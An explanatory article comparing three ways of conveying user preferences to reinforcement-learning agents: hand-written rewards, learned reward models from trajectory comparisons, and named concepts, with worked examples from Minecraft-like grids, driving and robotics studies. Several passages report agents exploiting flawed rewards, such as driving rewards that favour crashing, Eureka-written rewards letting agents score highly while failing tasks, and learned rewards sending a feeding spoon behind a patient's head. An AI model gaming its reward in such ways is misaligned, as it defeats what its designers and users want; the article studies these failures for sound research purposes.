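# Telling a learning agent what you want in shared concepts, and how this compares with reward functions and trajectory comparisons

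## An agent, its reward and three ways to state a preference

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, its reward, and training changes the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs and simulated and real robots, and to fine-tune language models.

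People who use such an agent tend to care about more than whether the job gets done. Someone may want a robot to keep out of one room, or to move quietly at night. There are three main ways to get such a preference into the training. The user can write it into the reward as a formula. She can watch pairs of recorded behaviours and say which she prefers, and a program then infers a reward from her answers. Or she can state the preference in concepts that she understands and that the software can detect in its own data, such as "storage area" or "soft movement". She could also demonstrate the behaviour, but Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022), in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, consider this usually out of reach for non-experts, who would need the skill and equipment to steer the robot themselves.

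### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022), in *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, give it six parts:

- a set of states, the situations the world can be in;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), the number the agent receives for that move;
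- a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less;
- a set of starting states.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to contain everything about the past that still matters. If the agent picked up a plank ten steps ago, the state must record that it is carrying one.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. When the agent follows a policy, it produces a trajectory, the sequence of states it passes through and, usually, the actions it takes. A trajectory earns r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where each r is the reward at one step. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps later counts for 7.29. The best policy is the one whose trajectories earn the most on average.

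At the start of training, the agent acts mostly at random. It estimates how much reward tends to follow each action in each state, corrects these estimates as rewards come in, and gradually favours the actions with higher estimates. It can keep the estimates in a table if the world is small, but uses a neural network if the world is large. In this basic version of the method, the designers can convey what they want only through the reward. If two courses of action earn the same total reward, training does not favour either, even if a person would prefer one of them.

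### The ladder and the storage area

Soni and colleagues illustrate the problem using a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft on a seven-by-seven grid. The agent's task is to drop a ladder at a target. It can turn left or right, move forward, pick up an object, use a crafting station, do nothing, or drop the ladder when it is next to the target and facing it. It can get a ladder in two ways. It can pick up a plank and make a ladder from it at the crafting station, or it can enter a storage area, pick up a broken ladder and repair it at the same station. Both routes complete the task, but the user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area.

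A reward-maximising agent can still end up in the storage area. Suppose delivery earns 20 points, each step loses 1, and there is no discounting. If the plank route takes 16 steps and the broken-ladder route takes 12, the plank route earns 4 points and the broken-ladder route earns 8. Training therefore settles on the broken-ladder route, because the reward doesn't account for the storage area.

In their experiments, Soni and colleagues added a bonus for picking up the broken ladder, so that the best policy under the default reward always breaks the user's rule. If an agent follows the rule after the user states her preference, the statement must be the cause. Because the researchers built in this conflict, the example cannot show how often a real system's default behaviour conflicts with what its users want. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration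 of Task-Structure* (2026) says this happens "almost always" for robots that reach real users, but only as a remark in a review of earlier work, and it gives no count.

In this example, the agent's state is an encoding that the user cannot interpret. The pictures of the grid that Soni and colleagues used for recognising concepts, for instance, measure 56 by 56 pixels in three colours, or 9,408 numbers, none of which stands for "in the storage area".

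### The task and the preference

The agent's task is to deliver the ladder, and staying out of the storage area is a preference about how it does so. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) give a practical reason for separating the two. Designers can typically define the task reward once and reuse it for every user, but they have to design a new reward for each preference, so the design work grows in proportion to the number of different behaviours people ask for. In the simplest case, the agent trains on the task reward plus an extra term for the preference. A second user who does not mind the storage area but wants to save the planks would need a different extra term and the same task reward.

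The task is not always this easy to separate from the preferred way of doing it. If a robot has to walk like a person, how it walks is most of the task. Some preferences also concern the order in which an agent does things. A reward that depends only on the current step cannot capture these unless the state records what has already happened. "Stay out of the storage area" is simpler because any single state shows whether the agent is obeying it.

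### Three ways to say "stay out"

To write her preference as a reward, the user adds a penalty for every step in the storage area. She must express "in the storage area" in terms of pixel values or codes and choose the size of the penalty. On the invented map, suppose that two of the twelve steps on the broken-ladder route lie inside the area. With a penalty of 1 per step, that route still earns 6 points and the plank route earns 4, so the agent enters the area. With a penalty of 3, the broken-ladder route earns 2, so the agent takes the plank route. On another map, where the plank route takes 25 steps and earns −5, the agent enters the area even with a penalty of 3.

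With trajectory comparisons, the user watches two clips and picks the one she prefers, without writing anything. Suppose she picks a clip in which the agent fetches the plank over one in which it fetches the broken ladder. After many such choices, a program fits a reward model to them, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two clips' total rewards into the probability that a person prefers one of them. A single choice doesn't show her reason. She may dislike the storage area, repaired ladders, or something about the way the agent turned a corner. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that comparisons in general determine only the order of the clips, not a unique reward for each step. To address this, it has people label their reason along with their choice, which is a step towards naming a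 concept.

The user can name the concept by asking the agent to avoid every state in which the fact *in_storage_area* is true. If the software can already recognize those states, she need not supply anything else. If it cannot, it has to learn the concept. PRESCA, the system that Soni and colleagues built, learns it from the user's yes-or-no answers about individual states.

All three approaches normally produce a reward function, which the agent then maximises as usual, although some methods adjust the policy directly from the comparisons. The approaches differ in what they require of the person. To write a formula, she must know the agent's encoding and be able to weigh points against each other. To compare trajectories, she only needs to watch them and choose between them, which takes some patience. To use a named concept, she needs a word for what she wants and software that can apply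 the word correctly.

### Concepts, groundings and the shared vocabulary

In this literature, a concept is a property with a name the user understands. Soni and colleagues work with concepts that are either true or false of a state, such as being in the storage area or having a ladder. Guan and colleagues work with attributes, which are concepts that come in degrees and belong to a whole trajectory. They assume a function that takes an attribute and a trajectory and returns a number for the attribute's strength in that trajectory. They score trajectories rather than single states because some attributes, such as softness of movement, are visible only over a stretch of time, even though others, such as the length of a walking robot's step, are visible at a single moment.

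Researchers on language models also use the word "concept". *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) counts helpfulness and correctness among the concepts people use to judge a model's answers. This is a much looser use of the term, because two careful readers may disagree about whether an answer was helpful, whereas anyone who looks at the grid can check whether the agent is in the storage area.

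The grounding of a concept is the mapping from the agent's own data to the concept. For *in_storage_area* it is a classifier, a trained program that takes a picture of the grid and returns true if the agent is in the storage area and false otherwise. The storage area is a green region that is there whether or not the agent is inside it, so a classifier that only detected green could not tell the two cases apart. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, say that a grounding should approximate how the end user would apply the word. They also expect any learned grounding to be "noisy at best". A system that relies on one must either tolerate its mistakes or ask the user to clear them up.

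The shared vocabulary consists of concepts that the user understands and the agent has groundings for. A word without a grounding cannot affect the agent's behaviour, and the user cannot refer to a feature that a neural network has learned if she has no name for it. Kambhampati and colleagues see little reason to expect that the abstractions a learning system creates by itself will match human ones. They ask only that the agent have an interface made of human concepts, not that it use them in its internal reasoning.

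Any such vocabulary will be incomplete, since users want different things and nobody can list them all beforehand. Soni and colleagues therefore let users add to it. Once one user has taught the agent a concept, later users can use it too. This spreads the effort of teaching over many people, provided that later users need the same concept and mean the same thing by it.

### Explicit and tacit preferences

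An explicit preference is one that a person can state in words, such as keeping the agent out of the storage area. A tacit preference is one that a person can recognise in behaviour but cannot state. Guan and colleagues give the example of a simulated humanoid robot's gait. The standard reward for that robot combines explicit quantities such as speed and the force of its movements. An agent trained on it learns to run at the required speed but looks unnatural. Most people would notice this at once, but very few could write down what makes a gait natural.

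Many wishes contain some of each. Guan and colleagues imagine the owner of a household humanoid who cannot define natural walking but can ask the robot to walk "more softly" and take smaller steps while people are asleep. She only has to say in which direction the current gait should change, without fully describing the gait she wants.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure the explicit and tacit parts of preference using human judgements of texts. They gathered 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts, including which software changes maintainers merged, which papers a conference accepted and which jokes readers voted up. They trained one model on the full texts and another only on scores for criteria that someone could write down, then compared how well each predicted the judgements. The stated criteria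 covered at least 85 per cent of the preference in code, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61 and 85 per cent in humour, creative writing and peer review. The researchers call the remainder a gap and do not claim to have shown that it is tacit knowledge. Judgements of texts, many of them made by whole communities, also differ from one person's wish about how a robot should walk. Still, the figures suggest that "explicit" and "tacit" are better treated as shares of a preference than as two separate kinds.

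### What the camps disagree about

Much of the dispute is about how many answers people must give, and how difficult those answers are, before the agent behaves as wanted. Kambhampati and colleagues grant that comparing raw behaviour can in principle convey both explicit and tacit preferences, but they call it "wildly cumbersome" for the explicit ones. A defender of comparisons can answer that concepts take effort too, because someone has to label the examples from which the agent learns them, and that a fair count includes those labels. A defender of written rewards can point out that a formula needs no labels if an expert is available to write it.

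If the available concepts cover what people want from their agents, comparisons are a needlessly indirect way to convey it. But when the concepts leave out something people care about, an agent that follows the stated preference exactly may still behave in a way its user dislikes, and comparisons might have revealed the omission. Even a preference that the concepts can fully express can go wrong if the user and agent understand a word differently. For example, a classifier may agree with the user on every state she has labelled and disagree with her on the next.

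The newest disagreement is whether people still need to build a shared vocabulary by hand, now that language models accept ordinary sentences. Qian and colleagues already use one to turn a written description of the wanted behaviour into reward functions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, are more doubtful about robots that run directly on spoken or written instructions. They describe a household robot that freezes when someone asks it to clear the table so that she can work there, but succeeds when told to pick up the white mug and put it in the bin. In their tests of current robot policies, performance fell comparatively little when instructions identified an object by its place in the scene, and much further when they left the robot to infer what to do.

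## Writing the reward function directly

### The case for a formula

A written reward function is exact, so it returns the same number for the same move every time. Anyone who can read it can work out what reward a behaviour will get before an agent has trained on it. Engineers can keep it under version control, change one weight and compare the new agent with the old one. Nobody has to label clips or answer questions. In some jobs the goal is already a number. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) mentions stock trading and tax collection, where researchers commonly use money as the reward.

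A reward model learned from people's answers is harder to check than a written formula, whose rewards an outsider can at least calculate. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate a learned model without already knowing the right reward, and they consider it unacceptable to trust one blindly in safety-critical work such as driving.

### A driving reward, term by term

Most written rewards are weighted sums. The researchers who built CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, published one with five terms:

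r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here Δd is the progress along the route since the last step, in metres, and Δv is the gain in speed, in km/h. Δc is new collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. Δs and Δo are the increases in the share of the car that overlaps the pavement and the opposite lane. Knox and colleagues calculated this reward for three trips on a one-kilometre route, assuming a speed of 60 km/h and a crash that wrecks the car in the opposite lane.

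| Trip | Progress | Speed | Damage | Leaving the lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crash halfway | 500 | 3 | −0.00002 | −2 | 501 |
| Arrive safely | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1,003 |

An agent therefore earns 501 more points for wrecking the car halfway through the trip than for leaving it parked. The damage itself subtracts 0.00002 points, which the agent earns back by driving 0.02 millimetres. Almost all the points it loses by crashing are those it would have earned on the second half of the trip.

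Knox and colleagues could do this calculation for nine published driving rewards, and seven of them gave more for the crash than for staying parked. (One of the seven came from a racing game, where road-safety standards don't apply.) The other two gave less for the crash but still favour driving that carries a high risk of one. One of these, for crossing a junction, gives 1 point for reaching the other side and takes away 0.01 points per step and 10 for a collision. On the researchers' assumptions, a safe crossing earns 0.8, waiting until time runs out earns −1, and a crash earns −10.1. Going therefore earns more on average than waiting if the car gets across on more than about 83 per cent of its attempts, which includes a car that crashes on one attempt in seven.

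By this test, none of the nine rewards required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American's. Under the strictest one, a car would be acceptable even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate such a driver does. These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but the gap is so wide that better estimates would hardly close it.

To fix the CARLA reward with a bigger crash penalty, the penalty would have to be about 100 million points before staying parked scored as well as driving with one crash every 100,000 kilometres. With a penalty that large, an agent that still drives badly would correctly learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

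Choosing the terms is no easier than choosing the weights. Suppose one car always stops halfway, while another completes half its trips and never starts the rest. A term for the share of the route covered gives both the same average, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service. To set the weights, they propose expressing every term in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. That would help with collisions, but it is less clear what price to put on a passenger's fright when the car brakes late.

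### Tuning by trial and error

All eight author teams who described their process to Knox and colleagues had designed their rewards by trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched what it did, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied with its behaviour. Knox and colleagues suspect, based on informal conversations, that the practice is common well beyond driving.

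Designers do all this tuning partly because a reward for only the real goal is often too sparse to learn from. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else. An agent that acts at random may never receive the 1. Designers therefore add hints along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Of the 19 driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 clearly used it. One penalised every lane change, which would also discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

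Engineers can safely give the ladder agent hints that guide it towards the crafting station. They give each state a value Φ, higher near the station, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′. Without discounting, a step away loses exactly what the step closer earned. If they instead gave a bonus for each step closer and no penalty for steps away, the agent could collect reward forever by walking back and forth. Over a long trajectory the Φ terms cancel, except for the starting state's, so the hints cannot change which of two trajectories from the same start is better. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this form of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the driving papers in detail. Eight used shaping, and none of those eight discussed a guarantee of this kind.

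Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to the conditions of the trial. The designer judges each version by how one learning algorithm performs after a certain amount of training, and the final version may fail with another algorithm or a longer run. Booth and colleagues observed expert practitioners under controlled conditions that imitated their usual way of working. They found evidence of overfitted rewards and of a second fault, which they call invalid task specification. The experts tended to ask how good each state and action was by itself, whereas the algorithm maximises total reward.

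The test environment, Hungry-Thirsty, shows how a reasonable-looking reward function can fail to produce the behavior its designer wants. An agent lives on a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it cannot eat while thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is for it to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Suppose a designer gives 10 points for a step with neither hunger nor thirst, 9 for hunger alone and 0 for any step with thirst. Each number looks reasonable next to the others. But an agent that eats must keep walking to the water while thirsty, and averages about 7 points a step at best. An agent that stands beside the water and never eats averages about 8, so training on this reward produces an agent that is always hungry.

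### Treating the formula as evidence

The methods so far take the written reward literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2017, inverse reward design, which treats the formula as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that she wrote a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind. The more a written reward w̃ leads to behaviour that is good by her true reward w in environment M, the likelier she is to have written it:

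P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M)

The constant β represents how reliably she designs rewards. Bayes' rule then turns the reward she wrote into a probability distribution over the rewards she may have meant.

Suppose a designer wrote a reward for the ladder task without mentioning the storage area, and before reading it we thought it equally likely that she would or wouldn't mind the agent going through that area. If her map had no storage area, she would have written the same reward either way, so the probability that she minds stays at 50 per cent. If the shortest route on her map ran through one, the omission is evidence that she doesn't mind. For example, if a designer who minds would forget to mention the area one time in ten, and one who doesn't mind would leave it out nine times in ten, the probability that she minds falls to 10 per cent. If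 the designer's map had no storage area, a cautious agent that meets one on a new map should keep out of it or ask.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea by letting the designer write a separate reward for each environment, so she doesn't have to find one formula that works in all of them. The method then combines her rewards into a single distribution. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) adds a way to choose her next environment so that hidden flaws in the reward show up early. In simulated driving, this found good rewards faster than picking environments at random or picking the ones that looked hardest. One useful test was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward led the car to crash. The designer in this experiment was a program that knew the true reward, so we can't infer from the result how well real designers would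 respond.

Inverse reward design also has a limit that matters for lay users. Knox and colleagues note that such methods have traditionally assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of terms someone chose beforehand, and learn only the weights. If no term detects the storage area, the distribution cannot represent uncertainty about it.

### Letting a language model write the code

Since about 2023, the most active work on written rewards has used language models to do the trial and error. Eureka, the best-known system, gives a model a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and prompts it to write a batch of reward functions in code. It trains a policy on each function, keeps the one whose policy did best, and gives the model a record of how the values of that function's terms changed during training. The model revises the code, and the cycle repeats.

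*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, describes one such round on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which passed the checks for coding errors. The best reward produced a policy that succeeded 89 per cent of the time, while the worst produced one that never succeeded. An engineer who wrote a single reward by hand could have got a result anywhere in that range, so trying eight at once is an advantage.

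Many failed rewards have familiar faults. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined Eureka's rewards on 20 tasks for robot hands. It reports that 21.2 per cent gave the agent no useful signal and another 10.4 per cent let it collect high reward while failing the task. The researchers were proposing a competing method, so they had a reason to look for faults in Eureka.

The October 2026 paper's main contribution is BIRD, a benchmark that runs different versions of this loop under the same conditions. The researchers compared six published methods on simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Five of the six trained 40 policies per search. REvolve, which keeps several groups of promising rewards where Eureka keeps only the best one, did best on three of the four task suites. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest.

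They then tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in existing methods. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward during training, instead of the last version;
- giving the language model a summary of the results;
- ranking the rewards by task success;
- showing the model the last four turns of the exchange.

Most of the rest, including many of the researchers' own ideas, made no clear difference.

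Ranking by task success requires a definition of success. In most of these methods, the definition is a formula that people wrote for the benchmark, so automating one reward still depends on another. The researchers checked how well such formulas match human judgement on HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, but raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed as they moved forward. To show that the formula was at fault, the researchers also programmed two movements by hand, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, and both earned a comparable score. In another suite, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's arm at one point pressed on it with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

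The human study had only two raters, both of whom helped write the paper. They did not know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study. Any resulting bias probably matters little for the humanoids, since 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. Across all the tasks, the raters agreed much less about naturalness (a rank correlation of 0.54) than about whether the robot had completed the task (0.83). Naturalness is the standard example of a tacit preference, and an automated search for better formulas will not produce natural movement unless someone includes naturalness in the score or the feedback.

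### Checking a reward against human judgement

A defender of written rewards can accept all this and answer that the remedy is better testing. If people can say which of two trajectories is better, a program can check whether the formula agrees. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

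(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

In their example, a safe drive earns 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that arrives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes earns 4 on average, so the reward function ranks it above the parked car, though a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The four options form six pairs, and the reward function ranks five of them as the person would, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. This score can be calculated without training an agent, so the check takes far less computing than a round of trial and error.

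Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, using Hungry-Thirsty and rewards that people had written for Booth and colleagues' study. The practitioners saw two reward functions and an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, and chose the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time. They did so 93 per cent of the time when they also had the score, and 95 per cent when a chart was added. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so the score was a very good guide to the right answer. The 65 per cent result matters more, because it weakens the claim that anyone competent can inspect a written reward. These were specialists reading short formulas for a tiny grid world, and without the score more than half of them did no better than chance.

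Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave a harder task to eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate. They had to choose the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must touch down on a pad. Six saw the score after every change and five did not. Agents trained on the first group's final rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for the second group's. With so few people these averages are rough (the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points), but the difference was statistically significant. The group that saw the score also reported a workload about 30 per cent lower.

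The work was slow even with the score. Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it. The score also requires the labelling that a written reward was supposed to avoid. For this study, one of the researchers acted as the domain expert and compared 148 pairs of clips. A program can fit the reward directly to those comparisons, as Muslimani and colleagues go on to do.

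### When the state is made of pixels

Whenever a reward was written or tuned in these studies, named quantities were available. Lunar Lander came with descriptions of its eight terms. CARLA reports how much of the car is on the pavement. Eureka's language model reads variable names in the simulator's source code. In practice, according to Muslimani and colleagues, the person who knows the task usually lacks the expertise to define a reward, so she explains what she wants and a practitioner translates it into a formula.

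The user of the ladder agent has no practitioner and no named quantities, only the pixels of the grid. A language model could turn her spoken request into code, but the code would still need a way to compute *in_storage_area* from those pixels. On this grid, a programmer might compute it by locating the agent in the image and comparing its position with the edges of the green region. For a camera in a real house, almost everyone would train a classifier on labelled examples instead of writing such a rule by hand. Only then could the reward be a simple penalty, like the one PRESCA adds once it has learned the concept.

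## Learning from comparisons of behaviour

### The case for comparisons

The user of the ladder agent could avoid both the formula and the classifier by watching clips of the agent and choosing between them. This is most useful for tacit preferences, such as preferring a natural gait, because a program can learn from people's choices even if nobody works out what those choices depend on.

Earlier researchers had used comparisons to train agents on small problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was the first to do this for large neural networks with a practical amount of human feedback, on tasks as hard as Atari video games. Its best-known result is a backflip by the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The researchers themselves compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an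 hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. The researchers could name the behaviour they wanted, but the software could not connect the word "backflip" to a movement, and they could not see how to write a reward function that would produce one.

Christiano and colleagues found that people compare clips much more consistently than they score them. Comparisons are limited, though, because people can only judge what they can see. The standard rewards for these simulated robots penalise large turning forces at the joints, but the researchers removed that penalty from the tasks because nobody watching a clip could see the forces.

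### From answers to a reward model

Three processes run side by side in this method:

1. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. The program takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person. She picks one, calls them equally good, or says that she cannot compare them.
3. The program refits the reward model to all the answers so far.

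The person compares new clips as the agent trains, so they can correct faults that the reward model has caused. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons made at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

To fit the reward model, the program needs a rule that connects rewards with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each clip a strength of exp(R), where R is the total reward the model assigns to the clip's steps. The probability that a person picks a clip is that clip's share of the two strengths:

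P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A))

Only the difference between the totals matters. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

If the answers are independent, the program can multiply their probabilities to find how likely the whole set is under a given reward model. The best-fitting model makes this product as large as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into a quantity to minimise, the cross-entropy loss:

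loss = −Σ [μ_A ln P(A over B) + μ_B ln P(B over A)]

For each pair, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0 if the person picked A, and the other way round if she picked B. Both are ½ if she called the clips equally good. The program leaves out pairs she could not compare.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) uses a delivery game in which a van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Suppose the van starts six moves from the goal, with a coin two moves away in the opposite direction, and a person compares two clips of three moves each.

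| Clip | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: away from the goal, through the coin | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| B: straight towards the goal | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

A reward model with these values predicts that the person will pick A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73 per cent. The loss is 0.31 if she picks A and 1.31 if she picks B. If she picks B, training changes the model to make B more likely. It could do so by lowering the value of a coin from 1 to −1, which brings clip A's total to −4 and raises the probability of B to 73 per cent. Adding a total of 2 points to the squares that B crosses would give the same probability. Her answer fits both changes equally well, although the first produces an agent that avoids coins.

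Christiano and colleagues adjusted this basic method in two ways. They assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. They also trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and averaged their predictions.

### How much one answer tells

A choice between two clips has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. When the reward model already gives a 73 per cent probability that one clip will be preferred, the answer carries 0.84 bits on average. At 99 per cent, it carries 0.08 bits. Adding a third option, "equally good", raises the maximum to 1.58 bits.

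Suppose a person's choices depend on one of sixteen features, and the program doesn't know which. Even if every question halves the list, she has to answer four questions before the program can identify the feature. Comparisons of real clips rarely halve the list, because the clips differ in many ways at once.

If two features always occur together in the clips, no number of comparisons will show which one matters to the user. If the ladder agent picks up a broken ladder in every clip in which it enters the storage area, the reward model could learn to penalise either action, and nobody would notice until the agent found a storage area with planks in it. The user could clear this up in one sentence, but the method can't take a sentence as input.

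### How many answers it took

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors and gave them a description of one or two sentences for each task. The contractors took three to five seconds to compare two clips. On simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human answers did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The human answers ranged from half as useful to just as useful as those of a simulated user that always picked the clip with more true reward.

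The Atari games took 5,500 answers each, and the results varied. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent did better than one trained on the real score with the same kind of algorithm. People gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car, which worked as reward shaping. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run.

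The answers covered less than 1 per cent of the agents' interactions with their environments. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. That is cheap for a company that trains one agent for many customers, but even 700 answers is a lot to ask of someone who owns a single household robot and wants it to walk more softly.

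### Good predictions, bad behaviour

An agent trained on a reward model can perform badly even when the model predicts almost every comparison correctly. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, call this reward misidentification. For each of several simulated robot tasks, they generated 324 trajectories by making a trained expert act at random some of the time. A simulated user then compared all 52,326 possible pairs using the true reward. At four seconds per pair, a person would need 58 hours to do this. The researchers tested each reward model on comparisons between new trajectories and then trained an agent on it.

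| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the robot must bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. In the recordings, it nearly always approached from the front, so the reward model learned to favour moving the spoon further in that direction instead of closer to the mouth. Moving in that direction brings the spoon closer only until it reaches the mouth, but the learned reward keeps rising after that, so it encouraged the robot to move the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, good trajectories happened to include slightly faster joint movements, and the trained arm folded up and spun.

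The test did not reveal these faults because its comparisons came from the same kinds of trajectories as the training data. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to maximise predicted reward, which takes it into situations that no recording covered. In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing agent a higher score than the successful one. The simulated user made no mistakes, so human error can't be the reason.

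Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 6 per cent to 60 per cent, but more comparisons barely helped with the other two tasks. Tien and colleagues also found a partial exception in the HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Although the trained agents still did worse than the expert, the learned reward was roughly right with 7,140 or more comparisons. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

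The fault gets worse if people judge by something the software does not record. When Tien and colleagues left the food out of the reward model's inputs, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97 to 4 per cent. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time, even though its inputs also left out the food.

For the scratching task, the reward model finally received one extra input, a flag that was true if the robot had completed a scratching motion. The flag is a concept with a grounding, and adding it improved performance dramatically. The model already had the positions and forces that define such a motion, but it had not learned from tens of thousands of comparisons to combine them.

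### How people really compare clips

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people judge a clip by the reward it contains. In the van example, many people would probably pick B because it takes the van towards the goal, even though A contains more reward. They would be judging each clip by how far its moves fall short of the best possible play. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this shortfall "regret".

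From the starting square, the van can earn at most 50 − 6 = 44 points, and it can still reach that total after clip B. Clip A earns −2 and leaves the van nine moves from the goal, where it can still earn 41, for a total of 39 and a regret of 5. When the formula uses regret instead of total reward, the probability of choosing A falls from 73 per cent to 0.7 per cent. If someone picks B for this reason, a program built on the assumption that she added up the rewards may wrongly infer that she dislikes coins.

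A third possibility is that people add the reward in the clip to the change in the van's prospects. This sum equals regret if nothing in the environment depends on chance, but otherwise the two can differ. For example, a winning lottery ticket improves its buyer's prospects, but buying it may still have been a poor decision. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022), by several of the same researchers, had found that regret predicts people's choices better than total reward does and leads to better learned rewards. Regret is harder to use because the program has to estimate the best possible play again each time it revises the reward, so most systems still use total reward.

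Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people compare paths instead of changing the formula. They taught participants how the delivery game awards points, so that the correct reward was known, and asked them to compare paths. When the screen also showed each path's total reward or its regret, participants' choices moved significantly towards the measure they saw. Each version had about 40 participants. A real system could not show these values, because calculating them requires the reward it is trying to learn.

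The other two methods would work in practice, but the researchers tested them on only nine or ten people per group. In one method, some participants learned to calculate total reward and others learned to calculate regret, and each group's choices moved closer to the formula it had learned. Compared with no training, training in regret led to better learned rewards and training in total reward led to worse ones. When participants trained on the delivery game and then judged a different game, only the total-reward group's choices shifted significantly. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired the regret group.

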